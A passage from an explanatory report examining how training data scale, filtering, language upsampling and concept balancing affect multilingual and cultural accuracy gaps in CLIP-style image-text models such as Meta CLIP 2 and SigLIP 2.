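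The largest model found the right Telugu caption for 3.6% of pictures when trained on 1 billion image-text pairs, 26.9% with 10 billion and 34.7% with 100 billion. Accuracy for Maori, the rarest of the seven languages, stayed at around 1% throughout.

Larger models did better in every group of languages, but the gap between the groups did not shrink. With the full crawl, the gap between high- and low-resource languages was 27.6 points in the smallest model and 29.1 in the largest. More data narrowed the gap a little in the largest model, from 33.2 points with 1 billion pairs to 29.1 with the full crawl.

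### Whether the gaps between groups narrowed

Wang and colleagues write that training on 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion also reduces disparity, which they define as the largest accuracy gap between groups. Their detailed results only partly support this. Each cell in the next table shows the change from 10 to 100 billion pairs. The income rows compare Dollar Street households earning up to $200 a month with those earning more than $1,998, and the region rows compare African and European pictures in GeoDE.

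| Comparison and model | Poorest homes or Africa | Richest homes or Europe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, smallest | 31.6 → 32.0 | 61.5 → 61.0 | 29.9 → 29.0 |
| Income, middle | 35.7 → 33.7 | 65.5 → 64.1 | 29.8 → 30.4 |
| Income, largest | 33.9 → 34.1 | 66.9 → 66.1 | 33.0 → 32.1 |
| Region, smallest | 88.4 → 88.9 | 94.0 → 93.3 | 5.5 → 4.4 |
| Region, middle | 91.8 → 93.5 | 95.8 → 96.3 | 4.0 → 2.8 |
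| Region, largest | 93.4 → 93.6 | 96.5 → 96.3 | 3.0 → 2.7 |

The income gap hardly changed. In the largest model it shrank by 0.9 points, but about four-fifths of that reduction came from lower accuracy for the richest homes. In the middle model, accuracy fell for both the richest and poorest homes, and the gap grew.

The regional gap shrank in all three models, but only the middle one clearly improved for Africa, by 1.7 points. In the other two, more than half of the narrowing came from losses in Europe. There is only one result for each model and collection, so changes of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

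### The growing cost of a filter

Most developers can't collect 100 billion pairs, but they may find it easier to filter less. To measure how filtering affects accuracy, Wang and colleagues compared their two filtered sets, one selected by CLIP and one by their own model, with an equally large random sample of English pairs. The table shows average accuracy early in training, after 1 billion examples, and at the end, after 30 billion.

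| Collection | Western tests, early | Western tests, end | Cultural tests, early | Cultural tests, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, unfiltered | 68.5 | 76.8 | 39.2 | 50.5 |
| CLIP filter | 71.9 | 77.9 | 38.4 | 45.0 |
| Own filter | 70.8 | 76.6 | 33.7 | 38.2 |

The CLIP filter's advantage on Western tests shrank from 3.4 to 1.1 points during training, while its disadvantage on cultural tests grew from 0.8 to 5.5 points. Short training runs therefore make a filter look better than it is. A developer who chooses a filter after a short trial may miss most of the cultural loss.

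The unfiltered sample and the CLIP selection are both in English, so discarding other languages cannot explain the 5.5-point difference between them. CLIP filtering must also have removed English pairs that help a model learn about different places.

The team's own filter had lost its advantage on Western tests by the end and did far worse on the cultural average. But it was the most accurate at naming Dollar Street objects, at 52.9% compared with 50.6% for the unfiltered sample and 48.6% for CLIP's selection. A filter can improve recognition of household objects while removing much of the data that helps a model tell where a photograph was taken. The cultural average combines these two skills, and four of its six tests are about places or landmarks.

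### Raising seven languages to 1%

A developer who cannot find more Telugu pairs can train on the existing ones more often, which is called upsampling. Wang and colleagues raised each of the seven low-resource languages to 1% of the training examples, drew the other 93% from the original data, and retrained the middle-sized model. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which this model, trained on data from the full crawl, found the right caption.

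| Language | Share of crawl | Increase | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maori | 0.001% | about 1,000-fold | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Telugu | 0.036% | 28-fold | 30.3 | 33.7 |
| Swahili | 0.046% | 22-fold | 20.5 | 34.2 |
| Filipino | 0.111% | 9-fold | 28.6 | 39.8 |
| Bengali | 0.113% | 9-fold | 36.3 | 38.5 |
| Hebrew | 0.240% | 4-fold | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| Hindi | 0.267% | 4-fold | 36.5 | 36.5 |

The increase is also the number of times the model processes each pair. Training covers 100 billion examples, so 1% is a billion. The crawl has about 36 million Telugu pairs, and 1 billion ÷ 36 million is about 28. With only a million or so Maori pairs, each appears about 1,000 times. (The Maori share is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 670 to 2,000.)

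Repeating examples exposes the model to the same words and pictures more often but adds no new ones. Maori accuracy rose nearly fivefold but remained below 4%. Among the other languages, larger increases in exposure did not reliably produce larger gains. Swahili and Filipino improved by 11 to 14 points, while Telugu improved by 3 despite a larger increase in exposure than either.

Rebalancing a smaller collection requires extreme repetition. A random tenth of the crawl has about 3.6 million Telugu pairs and 100,000 Maori pairs, so each Telugu pair appears about 280 times in training and each Maori pair about 10,000 times. Even so, average accuracy in the seven languages was 28.0% with the rebalanced tenth and 25.0% with the full crawl in its original proportions. For these languages, changing the proportions helped more than collecting ten times as much data.

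With the full crawl, upsampling raised scores in the seven languages by 4.9 points on average, but lowered them by 0.3 points in the high-resource languages and 0.7 points on the Western tests. The average on the cultural tests rose by 0.7 points, but the whole gain came from one test, placing GeoDE pictures in a country. Accuracy at placing Dollar Street photographs fell by 1.1 points, and accuracy at naming objects in African GeoDE pictures fell by 0.9. Training on more Swahili captions evidently did not help the model name African objects in English.

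The number of languages that can benefit is also limited. At 1% each, seven languages take up 7% of the training, and a hundred would take up all of it.

### Balancing concepts within each language

Meta CLIP 2 balances concepts instead of languages. Chuang and colleagues compiled a word list for each language from Wikipedia and a multilingual dictionary. A program searches each caption for entries on the list for the caption's language, discards captions that match nothing, and limits how often common entries appear.

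If an entry occurs in n captions and the limit is t, the program selects each of those captions for that entry with probability

p = 1 if n is at most t, and t ÷ n otherwise

For a large English collection, t is 170,000. If "dog" appears in 17 million captions, each of those captions has a 1% chance of being selected through that word. If "Milad Tower" appears in 2,000, the program keeps them all. A caption is kept if it is selected through any of its entries, so "dog at the Milad Tower" is certain to stay.

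The English limit would be too high for a language with fewer captions. If the Swahili word for dog appeared in 100,000 captions, the program would keep every one, and common words would crowd out rare ones. Chuang and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each language, chosen so that entries below it account for 6% of all matches, as they do in English.

Keeping the lists separate matters because the same word can mean different things in different languages. "Mit" means "with" in German but probably refers to a university in English. With a small model, merging all the lists lowered ImageNet accuracy from 66.9% to 62.1%.

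This method needs no scoring model, so it avoids CLIP's bias toward familiar pictures. But it does not balance countries or languages, and it treats all pictures with the same word alike. A landmark in Tehran has its own name and so its own entry on the list, while a Kenyan kitchen and a Texan one, both captioned "kitchen", share the limited places under one entry. That may help explain why Meta's worldwide data improved accuracy on landmarks far more than on household objects.

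### The curse of multilinguality

Multilingual models are often worse in English than English-only models of the same design, a problem researchers call the curse of multilinguality. This is partly because the languages share a fixed amount of training, so each gets less. They also share a fixed number of parameters, and a small model may have too few to learn them all well.

The web page for Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) attributes the curse of multilinguality to insufficient model capacity. But the ImageNet results show that capacity alone is not enough. The larger model outperformed its English-only counterpart only with extra training, and the smaller model did worse than its counterpart even with extra training.

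English data also helped with other languages. In the larger model, adding English pairs to the non-English ones raised accuracy at finding captions in 36 languages from 59.9% to 64.3%. On Babel-ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 49.9% to 50.2%.

Chuang and colleagues conclude that English and non-English data can benefit each other, but their experiment supports this only when a developer can train for longer. Their best model processed 2.3 times as many image-text pairs as the English-only one, and they did not train an English-only model for that long, so the experiment does not show that other languages are the best use of the extra computing. They also enlarged the batches by the same factor, which gives the model more wrong captions to reject at each step and might itself have raised accuracy.

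A model that loses no accuracy in English may still work better in some languages than in others. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) compared two sizes of multilingual CLIP on driving scenes. It measured how closely the part of a picture matched by a translated prompt overlapped with the part matched by the English one, where 1 is a perfect overlap. Low-resource languages scored 0.114 lower than high-resource ones in the smaller model and 0.143 lower in the larger one. Luxembourgish and Basque scored worse in the larger model, while Arabic and Chinese scored better. The larger model's design may have suited driving scenes less well, so size is not the only possible cause of the wider gap. However, the gap did not narrow with size in Wang and colleagues' models either.

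### SigLIP 2's mixture

Google's SigLIP 2 limits the loss of accuracy in English by taking only a tenth of its training pairs from non-English pages. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) compared the model with mSigLIP, an earlier version trained on multilingual data. At the same size and resolution, SigLIP 2 scored 83.4% on ImageNet and mSigLIP scored 80.8%. Averaged over 36 languages, SigLIP 2 found the right picture for 48.1% of captions, close to mSigLIP's 50.0%, but found the right caption for only 57.5% of pictures, compared with mSigLIP's 62.8%.

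SigLIP 2's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, may contribute to that deficit along with the small share of non-English data. It comes from Google's Gemma language models. When Chuang and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their tokenizers, the one with Gemma's scored 26.1% on Babel-ImageNet and the one with mSigLIP's scored 31.5%. Changing the tokenizer might therefore recover some accuracy in other languages without adding non-English pairs.

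SigLIP 2 also did better than the original SigLIP on cultural tests. In models of the same size, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 55.2% on Dollar Street objects and from 36.2% to 44.4% at identifying the region of GeoDE pictures. But when Tschannen and colleagues broke the results down by income and region, they found "very minor benefits, or no benefits". They also added several new training methods, such as having the model write captions and fill in hidden parts of pictures, so the gains cannot be credited to the data alone.

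### Paying for the missing pictures

All of these methods either rearrange what people have already put on the web or collect more of it. If few families in Burundi post captioned pictures of their kitchens, a larger crawl will still contain few such pictures. Training questions built from Wikidata, like those used to train CulturalPangea, are similarly limited to what volunteers have catalogued.

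The alternative is to pay people to take photographs. *Annotations on a Budget* (Ignat, Bai and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from GeoDE's organisers that fair pay is about $1.08 per picture, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, matching the 36 million Telugu pairs in Google's crawl would cost about $39 million. Commissioned pictures are therefore better suited to testing a model or adjusting one already trained on web data.

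To make better use of a small budget, Ignat and colleagues looked for the objects and countries whose images differ most from existing training data. They combined Dollar Street and GeoDE, which gave them 1,501 topic-country pairs, such as cooking pots in Nepal. For each pair, they averaged the numerical representations of its images and compared the result with the average for the same topic in ImageNet and LAION. They did this with three models (CLIP, ALIGN and BLIP-2) and selected the pairs whose similarity was below average in all three.

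This left 422 of the 1,501 combinations, or 28%. Collecting 100 new pictures for each would cost about $46,000, compared with $162,000 for the full set. More than half of the topics for Nepal, Nigeria, the Philippines and Indonesia needed pictures, while none of the few topics available for France or Austria did.

The 422 combinations are a list of priorities rather than a measure of how much is missing, because about half of any dataset will score below its own average, however good the coverage. The method also selected medicine, spices, ceilings, clothes and make-up in the United States, which suggests that it partly detects differences in how people took or labelled the pictures. The team had to exclude another 3,329 combinations with fewer than ten pictures each, where the shortage is probably worst.

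Ignat and colleagues also suggest supplementing a country's scarce pictures of a topic, such as stoves, with pictures from countries where stoves look similar. They report that this improved performance and reduced annotation costs. The similar countries have to be chosen separately for each topic, because two countries with similar stoves may have quite different houses. The method also requires at least a few pictures from the country that lacks data, and it cannot supply pictures of objects that exist only there.
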